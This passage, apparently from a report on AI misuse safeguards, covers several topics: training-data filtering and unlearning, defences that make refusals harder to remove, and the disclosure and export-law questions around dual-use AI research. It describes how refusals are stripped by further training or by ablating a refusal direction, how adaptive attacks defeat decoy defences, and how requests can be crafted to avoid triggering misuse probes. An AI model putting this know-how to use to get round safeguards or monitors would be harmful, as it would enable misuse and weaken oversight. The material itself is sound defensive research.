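They then trained each model further on medical articles and counted the tokens it took to match an unfiltered model at predicting such articles. The table shows the results for their largest models. Loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct text, so higher loss means worse performance. Changes in loss are relative to the unfiltered model, before any further training.

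| Method | Change in loss on general text | Change in loss on biology questions | Change in loss on medical questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

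Before the extra training, RMU reduced the model's medical knowledge the most, so a developer who tested only at that point would have chosen it. But the RMU model recovered that knowledge after 150,000 tokens of extra training, while the model with suppression needed about 14 times as many. Each method also made the model worse at biology, even though medicine was the target.

These figures look much worse for filtering than those of O'Brien and colleagues. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million. But the two tests measure different things. A model can probably learn to predict medical articles fairly well by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning facts for an exam. Medicine is also a broader subject, so more of it probably survives in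 the biology that the filter kept. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller. Still, the contrast shows that resistance to 300 million tokens is a result about one subject and one test.

Suppression is promising but still new. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text. The suppressed model's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared by the end of a longer run of further training. The developer must also apply the method during training, so it can't repair an existing model.

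### Unlearning and concept erasure

Retraining a large model is expensive, so unlearning would be very valuable if it worked reliably on finished models. It would also be the clearest example of how understanding a model can reduce its misuse, because the developer would find dangerous knowledge inside the model and remove it.

RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, became the standard method for comparison. The developer collects dangerous text and ordinary text, picks a layer, and trains the model to reduce this quantity:

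‖h(d) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(k) − h₀(k)‖²

Here h(d) is the model's activations on a piece of dangerous text, u is a random direction and c sets its size. Reducing the left-hand term pushes those activations towards something meaningless. In the right-hand term, h(k) is the model's activations on text whose knowledge the developer wants to keep, and h₀(k) is the original model's activations on the same text. Reducing this term keeps the rest of the model as it was. α sets the balance between the two terms.

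RMU changes the model's internals but requires little understanding of them. The developer has to know which texts are dangerous and which layer to scramble, but not what any activation represents.

Circuit breaking (Zou and colleagues, 2024) is similar, but it works at several layers and does not push activations toward a random direction. It pushes the activations for dangerous text until they are at right angles to their original direction, which is meant to erase any information that a linear probe could read. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering mainly with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking suppressed dangerous biology knowledge slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder test. Both methods reduced general ability only a little.

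The methods differed in how well they withstood further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. They cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that further training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and a little more training can bring them back. If this is right, training a model to unlearn virology may hide the knowledge in much the same way as training it to refuse.

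Models with circuit breaking had trouble using an answer that the researchers put in the prompt, whereas filtered models did not. Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked best across the range of tests, but none of the models withstood further training followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

#### Finding a concept before removing it

PISCES, a concept-erasure method that Barez and colleagues cover in their survey, requires more understanding of the model than RMU does. It uses an interpretability tool to break parts of the weights into separate features, much as a sparse autoencoder breaks up activations. An automated system labels the features and picks out those belonging to the unwanted concept. The method then removes them from the weights. The developer can inspect what the edit will remove before making it, which neither RMU nor filtering allows.

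This precision depends on the features' labels, which can mislead, as the living-room feature's label did. Dangerous knowledge is also hard to isolate. A single concept, such as a fictional character, may be fairly self-contained, but the ability to make a pathogen more dangerous draws on much of ordinary microbiology. Removing only the features with alarming labels may leave much of that ability in place, while removing everything it draws on will also remove the model's knowledge of ordinary microbiology.

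Teaching a model false information has also disappointed. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the results into the training text. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that biology-like text was enough to help the models guess, and that errors invented separately for each document did not form a coherent false belief.

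### Making refusal harder to remove

The other option is to leave the knowledge in the model and make its refusals harder to bypass. Three defences published between August and November 2026 try to do this, or to limit the damage when refusal fails. All three draw on research into how models represent harmful requests and refusal.

#### Decoy answers

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that attempts to remove a model's refusals will succeed, so he trains the model to give wrong answers once it no longer refuses. He borrows the idea from computer security, where defenders plant fake files for intruders to steal.

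He first collects dangerous requests that the model always refuses. For each one, he obtains a plausible answer that is wrong in one critical detail, such as a quantity or a temperature. He then trains the model to give these decoys only in the state that follows an attempt to remove refusal. Other training goals keep the released model refusing dangerous requests and answering ordinary ones as before. In a final stage, he trains the model on its own outputs, rewarding flawed answers over usable ones.

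He tested the defence on eight models, using chemical and biological requests that he had kept out of training. A language model judged whether each answer had a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why.

| Model | Fatally flawed answers without the defence | Fatally flawed answers with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% |
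| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% |

The defence met Russinovich's targets on seven of the eight models and failed on the smallest. It lowered scores only slightly on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The loss was larger on harmless questions about laboratory protocols, where gpt-oss-20b gave a specific wrong value about five percentage points more often.

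Someone trying to misuse a model can make the same request many times and combine the answers. When Russinovich combined 64 answers to each request, he recovered a fully usable procedure for 8% of requests to Qwen3-14B, 25% to gemma-4-31B and 63% to Qwen3.5-27B. Each percentage is based on only 24 requests, but the defence mostly failed on Qwen3.5-27B, even though half of that model's individual answers were fatally flawed.

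The decoys also have no effect on jailbreaks, which work on the released model without altering it. After further training on another model's answers, the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that were flawed fell from 83% to 30%. The defence is useless if the original version of the model is already public, because a misuser can download that instead.

A wrong answer about dangerous chemistry may itself be dangerous. Russinovich's audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' flawed outputs might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of those from undefended models. People who innocently download an altered copy could also receive confident falsehoods. He says safe deployment would need closer supervision of the decoys than he has established.

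#### Decoy directions

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) protect the refusal mechanism itself. They run 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through a model to find the activation pattern that goes with refusal. They then rewrite the weights of components that contribute little to the model's output, so that harmful prompts make those components produce a strong signal unrelated to refusal. Attempts to remove refusal tend to act on this decoy and leave the real mechanism mostly intact.

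The change takes about two minutes on one processor, while defences that retrain the model take between one and 15 hours. After standard attempts to remove refusal, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 85% of harmful requests without the defence and 1.8% with it. Average compliance also stayed below 10% with the defence for Yi-1.5, Qwen3, Gemma-2, Mistral and GLM-4.

The edit lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a broad knowledge test from 68.1% to 66.8% and made it slightly worse at conversation. The model also accepted 91.6% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, down from 94.8%. A further edit raised this to 99.2%.

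The protection weakened badly when the researchers repeated their attempts and adapted them to the defence. Compliance reached 65% in the worst case, compared with 58% for the best retrained rival. Against an automated tool that searches for the most effective change to the weights, the defence held compliance to 18%, compared with 89% for the unprotected model, but one retrained rival held it to 1.3%. The researchers did not test the defence against further training, and it gave no advantage against jailbreaks that work through the meaning of a prompt.

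#### Inseparable refusal

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, weaken the internal signal that attempts to remove refusal rely on. They start by measuring how far apart a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie along the direction linked to refusal:

separation = (average for harmful − average for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

If the averages are 10 units apart and each group has a variance of 4, the separation is 10²/(4 + 4), or 12.5. If training narrows the gap to 2 units, the separation falls to 0.5 and the two groups overlap heavily.

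At every training step, the method picks out the prompts that are still easiest to tell apart and adjusts a small set of added weights to bring them closer together. It also trains the model to keep refusing what it refused before and answering what it answered before. Refusal must then depend on some other part of the computation, which is harder to locate.

The researchers, at JPMorgan Chase, tested the method on eight models of between 1 and 14 billion weights, from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. They compared it with six other defences under four kinds of attempt to remove refusal and one prompt-based jailbreak. They scored each defence with a single number:

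score = (1 − harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of general knowledge kept

The score penalises defences that look safe only because they have damaged the model. One competing defence cut harm on Llama-3.2-1B to almost nothing but also made the model refuse 86% of harmless requests.

INSEP averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence, a form of circuit breaking, and 0.47 for no defence. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score over the five tests was about 0.08, and general knowledge didn't decline. INSEP scored lowest on Mistral-7B, at 0.63, and another defence did better there in the worst case.

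Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP by training the model further on harmful examples, which is the most important test for filtering and unlearning. They also didn't test it against attacks optimised against the defended model, or compare it with decoy directions, which appeared after they had run their experiments. These are large gaps, since decoy directions looked nearly perfect until researchers adapted their attacks.

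INSEP may also interfere with probes, because it makes the activations for harmful and harmless requests more alike, at least along one direction. A probe might still use other differences, but a developer who used INSEP on a closed model would need to check that its misuse detector still worked.

### Whether understanding helps here

Methods that use no understanding of a model's internals have a better record of keeping dangerous knowledge from misusers than methods that do. Data filtering withstood far more additional training than circuit breaking, and suppression during training, which also ignores how the model stores knowledge, beat RMU by a wide margin. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

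Comparing filtering with unlearning is an imperfect test of whether understanding a model helps remove dangerous knowledge. Filtering acts before the model learns, while RMU and circuit breaking have to remove something the model has already learned, which is probably harder however well the developer understands the model. The two unlearning methods also use very little understanding. They scramble the activations that dangerous text produces, without any account of how the model stores or uses the knowledge, so their failures are weak evidence about what a full mechanistic account could do.

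The defences that protect refusal use interpretability findings more directly, and they need few enough resources that developers can apply them to finished models. They make casual attempts to remove refusal less effective, which may be enough to stop many people. But the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who gets past the defence gets all of it. A developer who releases a model with serious biological abilities would be unwise to rely on these defences alone.

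Understanding a model's workings has a clearer advantage when the dangerous knowledge comes from the prompt. Circuit breaking can partly block such knowledge, while filtering the training text cannot. A developer could reasonably use both methods and also protect the model's refusal behavior, though no published test appears to combine all three.

Better interpretability might also help a developer tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or only appears to. The main way to check now is to train the model further and see how fast the knowledge returns, but this can't rule out that a better attempt would recover it faster. O'Brien and colleagues say that little research has examined what separates deep from shallow ignorance inside a model. They have released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others can compare them.

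## Whether defenders or misusers gain more from knowing how a model works

The defences that protect a model's refusals and many attempts to remove those refusals both draw on research into how models represent refusal. If researchers discover which activations make a model refuse, a developer can reinforce those activations and a misuser can try to suppress them. The same is true of any safeguard that depends on a model's internals.

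According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), an attacker who knows which internal pathway produces a behaviour can disrupt it more precisely, and a defender can use the same knowledge to protect the model. Barez and colleagues give other examples. Steering vectors can push a model towards harmful behaviour as easily as away from it. Methods for editing facts in a model's weights can correct an error or plant a false claim, and planted claims become harder to notice as these methods become more precise. If the features that trigger a developer's monitor become public, people can look for requests that do not activate them.

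Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, built a safeguard that could help either defenders or misusers. Companies often use open-weight models that someone else has trained further, which can make them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Han and Takahashi found a direction in the original model's activations that is associated with safe behaviour, and packaged it as a small file of weight changes that a company can add to any model derived from that original.

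The researchers tested the file on eight other versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model. On average, these scored 4.9 points below the original on tests of resisting harmful requests, and the file raised their scores by 8.5 points. On four versions of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, it raised the scores by 5.6 points but made results on harmless requests 7.6 points worse, because the models refused more of them. It also lowered scores for knowledge and reasoning by 2.5 points. The researchers warn that someone could reverse the file's effect to weaken refusal. They did not test it against people who adapt their attacks to it.

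Such a finding is harder to use for defence than for attack. Han and Takahashi point out that a defender has to avoid blocking harmless requests or damaging the model's general ability. A misuser only needs the model to comply, and can accept some damage.

### Who can read and change the activations

To use a finding about how a model works directly, a person has to read or change the model's activations. The operator of a closed model can do this but its users cannot, while anyone can do it with an open-weight model. Whether defenders or misusers gain more therefore depends on whether the model's weights are open, as well as on who knows the finding.

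| | Finding kept private | Finding published |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed model** | The provider can use the finding on every request. Misusers can only try prompts and look at the replies. | Misusers can use the finding to write better prompts. The provider can change the model or its monitors in response. |
| **Open-weight model** | The developer can use the finding before release. Afterwards, anyone can study the model and find the same thing. | Anyone can use the finding on their own copy. Defenders can protect only the copies they run. |

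Defenders have the greatest advantage when a company studies its own closed model and keeps the results private. It can apply a probe to all its traffic without telling misusers what it detects. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the company's claims, so false confidence in a safeguard may last longer. It also prevents other companies from copying what works. The advantage also depends on keeping the weights secure, since someone who stole them would lack only the company's findings.

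If the company publishes the finding, misusers learn what to avoid but still cannot access the model's activations. Barez and colleagues suggest that publishing how a model refuses dangerous requests could help attackers write requests that do not trigger the refusal mechanism. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar risk for models that check software for security flaws. The researchers found an internal mechanism that responds to signs of safe code, and warn that attackers could write vulnerable code that does not trigger the model's learned safety patterns. They still conclude that the benefits of transparency outweigh the risks where security is critical, because people need to understand how such a model fails.

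A misuser of a closed model still has to turn the finding into a working prompt, and the provider can record each failed attempt or close the account. The misuser might avoid this by practising on an open-weight model and hoping the same trick works on the closed one.

With an open-weight model, finding a weakness early matters more than keeping it secret. A developer who discovers before release that its refusals are easy to remove can strengthen them, filter the training data or decide not to release the weights. After release, anyone can study the model, so keeping the finding private delays only the misusers who cannot discover it themselves. If misusers find the weakness first and tell nobody, companies that run the model will not know they need extra protection.

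Misusers gain the most from published findings about open-weight models. One skilled person can alter a copy and upload it for others, who need no skill beyond downloading it. Defenders gain too, because developers can build better safeguards into their next models, and companies can add protections like Han and Takahashi's to the copies they run, though misusers can leave those protections out of theirs.

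### Arguments for a defender's advantage

Marius Hobbhahn's forum post *The Defender’s Advantage of Interpretability* (2022) compares interpretability with research on dangerous viruses. Scientists who make a virus more dangerous to study it have created a threat, but may never produce a vaccine. Research on a vaccine against a whole family of viruses can protect people without anyone creating a more dangerous virus. Hobbhahn argues that most interpretability research is more like the vaccine research.

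Hobbhahn gives six reasons. Better interpretability tools would immediately help with alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, whereas using the same insights to make models more capable would take further work. Researchers can use the tools without building a more capable model, and without releasing one. Lessons from one kind of network often apply to others. Automated tools might eventually work fast enough to catch problems while a model is still in training, though he is uncertain about this. Finally, he thinks alignment will probably require interpretability, while developers can improve capabilities by trial and error.

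Hobbhahn's post is mainly about the danger that interpretability will speed up AI development, so only some of his reasons apply to misuse. A developer can indeed study a model's potential for misuse before releasing it, without making it more capable. But interpretability is less necessary for reducing misuse, since data filtering and access controls work without it. Hobbhahn also makes an exception for detailed knowledge of one specific phenomenon, which may give defenders almost no advantage. Knowing where a particular model's refusals come from is that kind of knowledge.

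Hobbhahn suggested that Neel Nanda's research on grokking might eventually improve AI capabilities. Grokking occurs when a network that has memorised its training examples later learns the general rule behind them. Nanda replied that he thought the risk was small because he had worked with toy models far from the most advanced systems. Hobbhahn agreed that the research was clearly beneficial overall.

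Another commenter argued that a powerful AI trained on the whole internet would know about any published interpretability tool and could learn to manipulate it. They wanted researchers to keep such work offline. A third commenter pointed out that this concern was different from Hobbhahn's. But human misusers can read the same publications, so a developer planning a safeguard against misuse would be wise to assume that they also know about these tools and could learn to manipulate them.

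### How insight can speed up capability

In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) argue that understanding models better makes them easier to improve. They cite Anthropic's work on induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text. Two papers on making models more capable gave this work as a core motivation.

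The post also cites Chinchilla, a project in which DeepMind studied how the size of a language model should grow with the available computing power and used the results to train a model that outperformed its competitors. This is weaker evidence about interpretability, because the researchers got their results by comparing models of different sizes, without needing to know what happened inside them.

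Faster progress affects misuse indirectly. A more capable model can raise p₁, the misuser's chance of success, unless safeguards also improve, and other developers may use the same insight in models with weaker safeguards. But the insight may also improve safeguards. One commenter on the post argued that a slightly more capable model could be safer overall if its extra ability made it easier for people to understand.

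Mckernon and Shovelain recommend choosing safer topics for interpretability research rather than ending it. These include working out an AI's values instead of its plans, and helping people understand AI instead of helping AI systems understand themselves. They also suggest sharing some results only with selected people, much as secure laboratories keep samples of smallpox. They acknowledge that if cautious researchers left the field, companies would continue the work for commercial reasons and might be less careful.

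Neither forum post measures how often interpretability research helps each side. For misuse, the evidence from working systems fits the access table better than the idea that one side has a general advantage. Google and Anthropic have used activations to detect misuse of closed models, while people have disabled the safeguards of thousands of open-weight models. This comparison may exaggerate how much interpretability helps misusers, because further training can remove refusals without anyone studying the activations.

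Barez and colleagues accept that interpretability is inherently dual-use, but conclude that this calls for responsible use and careful disclosure rather than restrictions on the research. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often helped both attack and defence, and that open research lets others check results and find hidden failures.

They recommend that researchers weigh the potential harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and sometimes leave them unpublished. Researchers who find a flaw in a deployed model should help its developer fix it before releasing the details. Developers may also test their safeguards against people who know exactly how the safeguards work. This advice is sensible for closed models, but developers cannot fix flaws in the copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

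### When publishing a finding helps defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce convincing fake text. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers often publish software flaws so others can fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether those arguments apply to AI research.

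Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it widely. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building.

Their framework has many parts, but three questions matter most for misuse:

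- Would misusers have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another?
- Can they understand and apply it, given their skill and resources?
- Can defenders find an effective fix, and will it reach the systems that need it?

The first two questions identify the people whom publication helps most, those who are skilled enough to use the finding but would not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on the form of publication, because a scientific insight helps skilled people most, while working code also helps people who could not have written it.

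Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the justification researchers sometimes give, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned that way, all of them would publish.

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in language models depends on a single direction in the activations, although later research found the mechanism to be more complicated. Han and Takahashi cite a result in which altering this mechanism led some open-weight models to comply with up to about 80% of the harmful requests in a standard test. For a finding like this, the answers to the three questions differ greatly between types of model.

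#### A closed model that the provider can patch

Misusers cannot read a closed model's activations, so few would discover the internal mechanism. Many would find jailbreaks by trial and error, though, and might have little need to know the mechanism. They would also find it difficult to apply this knowledge, because they could not change the activations and would have to work out which prompts produce a similar effect.

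The provider can respond by training the model further, changing its probes or checking its replies with a separate classifier. A change made on the provider's own computers protects every user at once, much as a fix to a website does. It may be less complete than a website fix, though, because training a model to resist one trick can leave it vulnerable to a slightly different one.

To see why the order of events matters, suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse a model each month, and that knowing about a weakness raises a person's chance of success by one percentage point. Of these, 100 would discover the weakness themselves, 300 could use it only if someone published it, and 600 could not use it either way.

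Without publication, the weakness adds one successful misuse a month (100 × 1%). With immediate publication, it adds four (400 × 1%). If the provider fixes the weakness completely after one month, publication adds three successes in that month but prevents one in every later month, so the two effects cancel out three months after the fix. If the researcher tells the provider privately and publishes only after the fix, misusers gain nothing from the publication, and other providers can still use it to check their own models.

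These figures assume that the provider would not have found the weakness without the researcher. They also leave out misusers who apply the published finding to other models.

#### An open-weight model that nobody can patch

If the model is open-weight, more misusers would probably discover the finding without help, because they can examine the model. Many would not need the finding, since they could train the model further to remove its refusals. These points are the best argument that publication does little additional harm. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a risk only by the most capable misusers, because many others have less skill and fewer resources.

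Applying the finding is also easier, and may require no skill once somebody shares an altered model. In the example, publication raises the number of extra successes from one to four a month. If ready-made copies let the remaining 600 people benefit too, the number rises to ten. Fixing the original model doesn't change the copies, so the harm continues for as long as people use them.

Developers may still be able to protect future models, since they need to know about the refusal mechanism to strengthen or disguise it before the next release. Publication can therefore reduce misuse of later models while increasing misuse of existing ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how much more dangerous the later models are, since a weak model that complies with every request may give misusers little help.

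Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their main reason was that AI can exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which software updates can't change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone.

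A weakness in a closed model's refusals is easier to fix because one company controls the model, which makes it closer to a software flaw than to most AI misuse. A weakness in an open-weight model is more like a flaw in a physical lock, which is fixed by replacing the lock. But replacing a lock takes the old one out of use, while old copies of an open-weight model can stay in use after a new version is released.

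Their framework covers only how publishing affects deliberate misuse. It leaves out wider benefits, such as scientific progress and public knowledge of what laboratories are doing, so a researcher could accept their analysis and still decide to publish. Publishing may also matter legally, because export law treats published information differently.

### Designing safeguards that people know about

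In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on a secret design, and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "The enemy knows the system being used." Relying on a secret design for protection is called security by obscurity.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains that hiding a well-built system's design can make an attacker's work harder, but relying mainly on secrecy is dangerous because it gives a false sense of security. An unpublished flaw still exists, and a malicious person may find it first. Openness helps because more people can look for flaws and designers can learn from one another's mistakes. For example, when the US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods, it publishes every candidate and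 invites outsiders to try to break it.

Hall and colleagues also describe how public attacks changed opinions about anonymous data. Companies and governments once released records with the names removed, believing this protected people. Researchers then showed they could identify individuals in such data, including Netflix viewing histories. The field gave up on perfect anonymity and developed methods with more precise guarantees. Publishing attacks on AI safeguards could similarly lead developers to replace claims that a model is impossible to jailbreak with more precise ones.

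A developer can apply Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that misusers know how a safeguard works and testing whether it still holds. Decoy directions failed this kind of test because their protection weakened badly once the researchers adapted their attacks to the defence, so much of it had depended on attackers not knowing about the decoy. Anthropic's classifiers come closer to meeting the principle. The company has published much of their design, including the formula for combining the two scores, but a misuser cannot calculate either score without the trained classifiers and the model's activations.

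#### Where the comparison with software fails

A cipher can have a public design because its security depends on a key, a short secret that its owner can change. An open-weight model has no equivalent secret, since anyone who can run it has all the weights. A developer could change the coefficients of a probe on a closed model, but the new probe might react to patterns similar to those the old one did, and so offer less protection than a new key.

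Hall and colleagues identify several differences between AI and ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, so publishing only the design gives outsiders an incomplete account. It may also be unclear whom a researcher should notify about a flaw. For example, if a model reveals private text from its training data, those affected could include the developer, the owner of the data and the people described in the text, and their interests may conflict.

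Developers train misuse detectors, like other AI systems, to do well on some measure, and people who know the measure can learn to satisfy it without doing what it was meant to encourage. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its full details are public.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" (2019) introduced Grover, a model for generating fake news. It found that when a detector was used to filter Grover's articles in advance, the articles that remained were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe cite this result as a reason not to make a detector freely available. The same reasoning would apply to a misuse probe, because people with access to it could check their requests privately and send only those it missed.

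Hall and colleagues note that security researchers have overwhelmingly defended work on dual-use tools such as encrypted messaging, which criminals use but which also protects journalists and dissidents. They say the parallel with AI is limited and depends on context. They also report an argument that biosecurity is a better comparison than cybersecurity, because flaws in AI systems, like weaknesses to a disease, are hard to fix.

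The principle is still useful for designing safeguards. A developer should build a safeguard that works even if misusers know about it, and can then keep some details private as an extra precaution. But the principle does not imply that researchers should publish every model weakness that nobody can repair.

### How researchers disclose sensitive findings

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately, allow time for a fix and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Many companies also pay for such reports, and Anthropic has offered rewards for universal jailbreaks. Hall and colleagues report that AI researchers face more obstacles, because the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the necessary tests, and developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. These restrictions make it harder for well-meaning researchers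 to report weaknesses and do little to stop people who already intend to break the rules.

In a staged release, developers publish less sensitive parts of their work first and hold back others until they have seen how people use the published parts. OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that holding GPT-2 back was futile. The Grover team gave its larger models to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later. Such a delay can give others time to prepare defences, but it works only while outsiders cannot easily build the same thing.

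Han and Takahashi plan to release their evaluation tools and the code for their method, but to review possible misuse before releasing the direction files and details of the layers involved. The review may not prevent much misuse, since a skilled person with the code and a public model could probably produce a similar file. It would still keep a ready-made version from people without those skills.

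*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) describes a tool that uses sparse autoencoders to examine how a model refuses dangerous biology requests. An attacker could use its scores as feedback while rewording a request. The project's licence forbids harmful use, and people must sign a statement to see the most restricted material. The signatures record who received it, though someone planning a biological attack would presumably be willing to lie. The researchers published their current findings openly because ordinary testing would reveal the same behaviour. They recommend that anyone who discovers a new internal mechanism for disabling refusal tell the model's developer before publishing it.

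*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets out similar rules for tests of how well models resist jailbreaks. Researchers can publish overall results, broad categories of attack, scoring methods and cleaned-up examples. Before releasing more, they should consider how severe the weakness is, whether it affects other models, whether attackers could exploit it at scale and whether anyone can patch it. They should also consider whether the information only documents the weakness or materially reduces the effort or expertise needed to exploit it.

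The benchmark's rules reflect the fact that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model. A researcher who finds a weakness in one can still warn the companies that run it and its developer, who may be able to protect the next version. But waiting for a fix before publishing makes no sense for copies that will never receive it. The researcher instead has to decide how much detail other defenders need and whether to share it privately.

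## What counts as dual-use, and how AI came to be covered

Export laws in many countries require a licence to send certain technology abroad but mostly exempt published technology. A researcher may therefore need a licence to email a finding to a foreign colleague, but not to publish the same finding in a journal.

"Dual-use" has two older legal meanings, and both have influenced how governments treat AI. In export law, it describes goods and technology with both civil and military uses. In the rules for biology, it describes well-intentioned research that someone else could use to cause harm.

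### Export law: items and transfers

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 member countries, is the main international agreement on dual-use exports. Its members keep a common list of goods, software and technology, and each country applies the list through its own law. Most entries are defined by technical measurements. A machine tool is listed, for example, if it can position its cutting edge precisely enough. Officials consider who the buyer is and how they plan to use the tool when deciding whether to grant a licence.

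The EU applies the list through Regulation 2021/821. Exporters need permission to send a listed item out of the EU, including by emailing a file or putting it online for people outside the EU. National authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they tell the exporter that the item may end up in a weapons programme.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers similar rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. BIS can also require an individual company to get a licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

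These laws control an item and its transfer. A company can usually build and use a listed machine at home without asking anyone.

The Wassenaar members and the EU exempt basic scientific research and technology already in the public domain from export controls. US rules also leave out most published technology, since a licence requirement could hardly keep foreign governments from reading it. But the United States still controls some published files that work as soon as someone loads them, including certain encryption software and files that a 3D printer can turn into a gun. The weights of an open-weight model are more like the gun file than a scientific paper, because anyone who downloads them can run the model, but US rules do not keep control of published weights in the same way.

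The members have already tried to separate attackers' software from defenders'. In 2013 they added tools for building and controlling "intrusion software" to the list. Security researchers objected that the new entry could prevent them from reporting flaws to colleagues abroad, and in 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

### Biology: experiments

In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make pest mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the new virus killed even some vaccinated mice. Cases like this led the US government to adopt a policy in 2012 on "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The policy covered work with 15 dangerous agents and toxins if the work might have any of seven effects, such as making an agent more harmful or more resistant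 to treatment. Officials reviewed such projects and could ask for changes before funding them.

This policy controls experiments, mostly through funding. Reviewers have to judge what an experiment might reveal before anyone has done it, which is harder than measuring a machine tool.

In 2024 the government broadened the policy and encouraged universities to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen, an early extension of the life-science rules to AI. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy.

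The biology rules have been hard to apply to scientific publishing. In 2011 two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then supported publishing revised versions. The Dutch government told one of the scientists, Ron Fouchier, that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence. The dispute arose because the public-domain exemption covers only information that is already public, and Fouchier's paper would not be public until the journal printed it. US rules give more leeway to researchers who intend to publish.

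### The 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 brought the word "dual-use" to general AI models. Under the order, a dual-use foundation model was one that:

- had learned from broad data, generally without human labels
- had at least tens of billions of weights
- was useful in a wide range of contexts
- exhibited, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

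The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last goes beyond misuse, since it concerns harm a model might cause on its own. None of the examples requires a military use, so the definition was closer to the biology rules than to export law.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share their weights but have different safeguards, so the definition would have treated them the same. In the formula for misuse risk, the definition concerned p₁ for someone who has got past the safeguards.

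The wording about easy modification matters most for open-weight models. Neither refusal training nor a probe would have excluded such a model from the definition, because anyone who runs it can undo the training and remove the probe.

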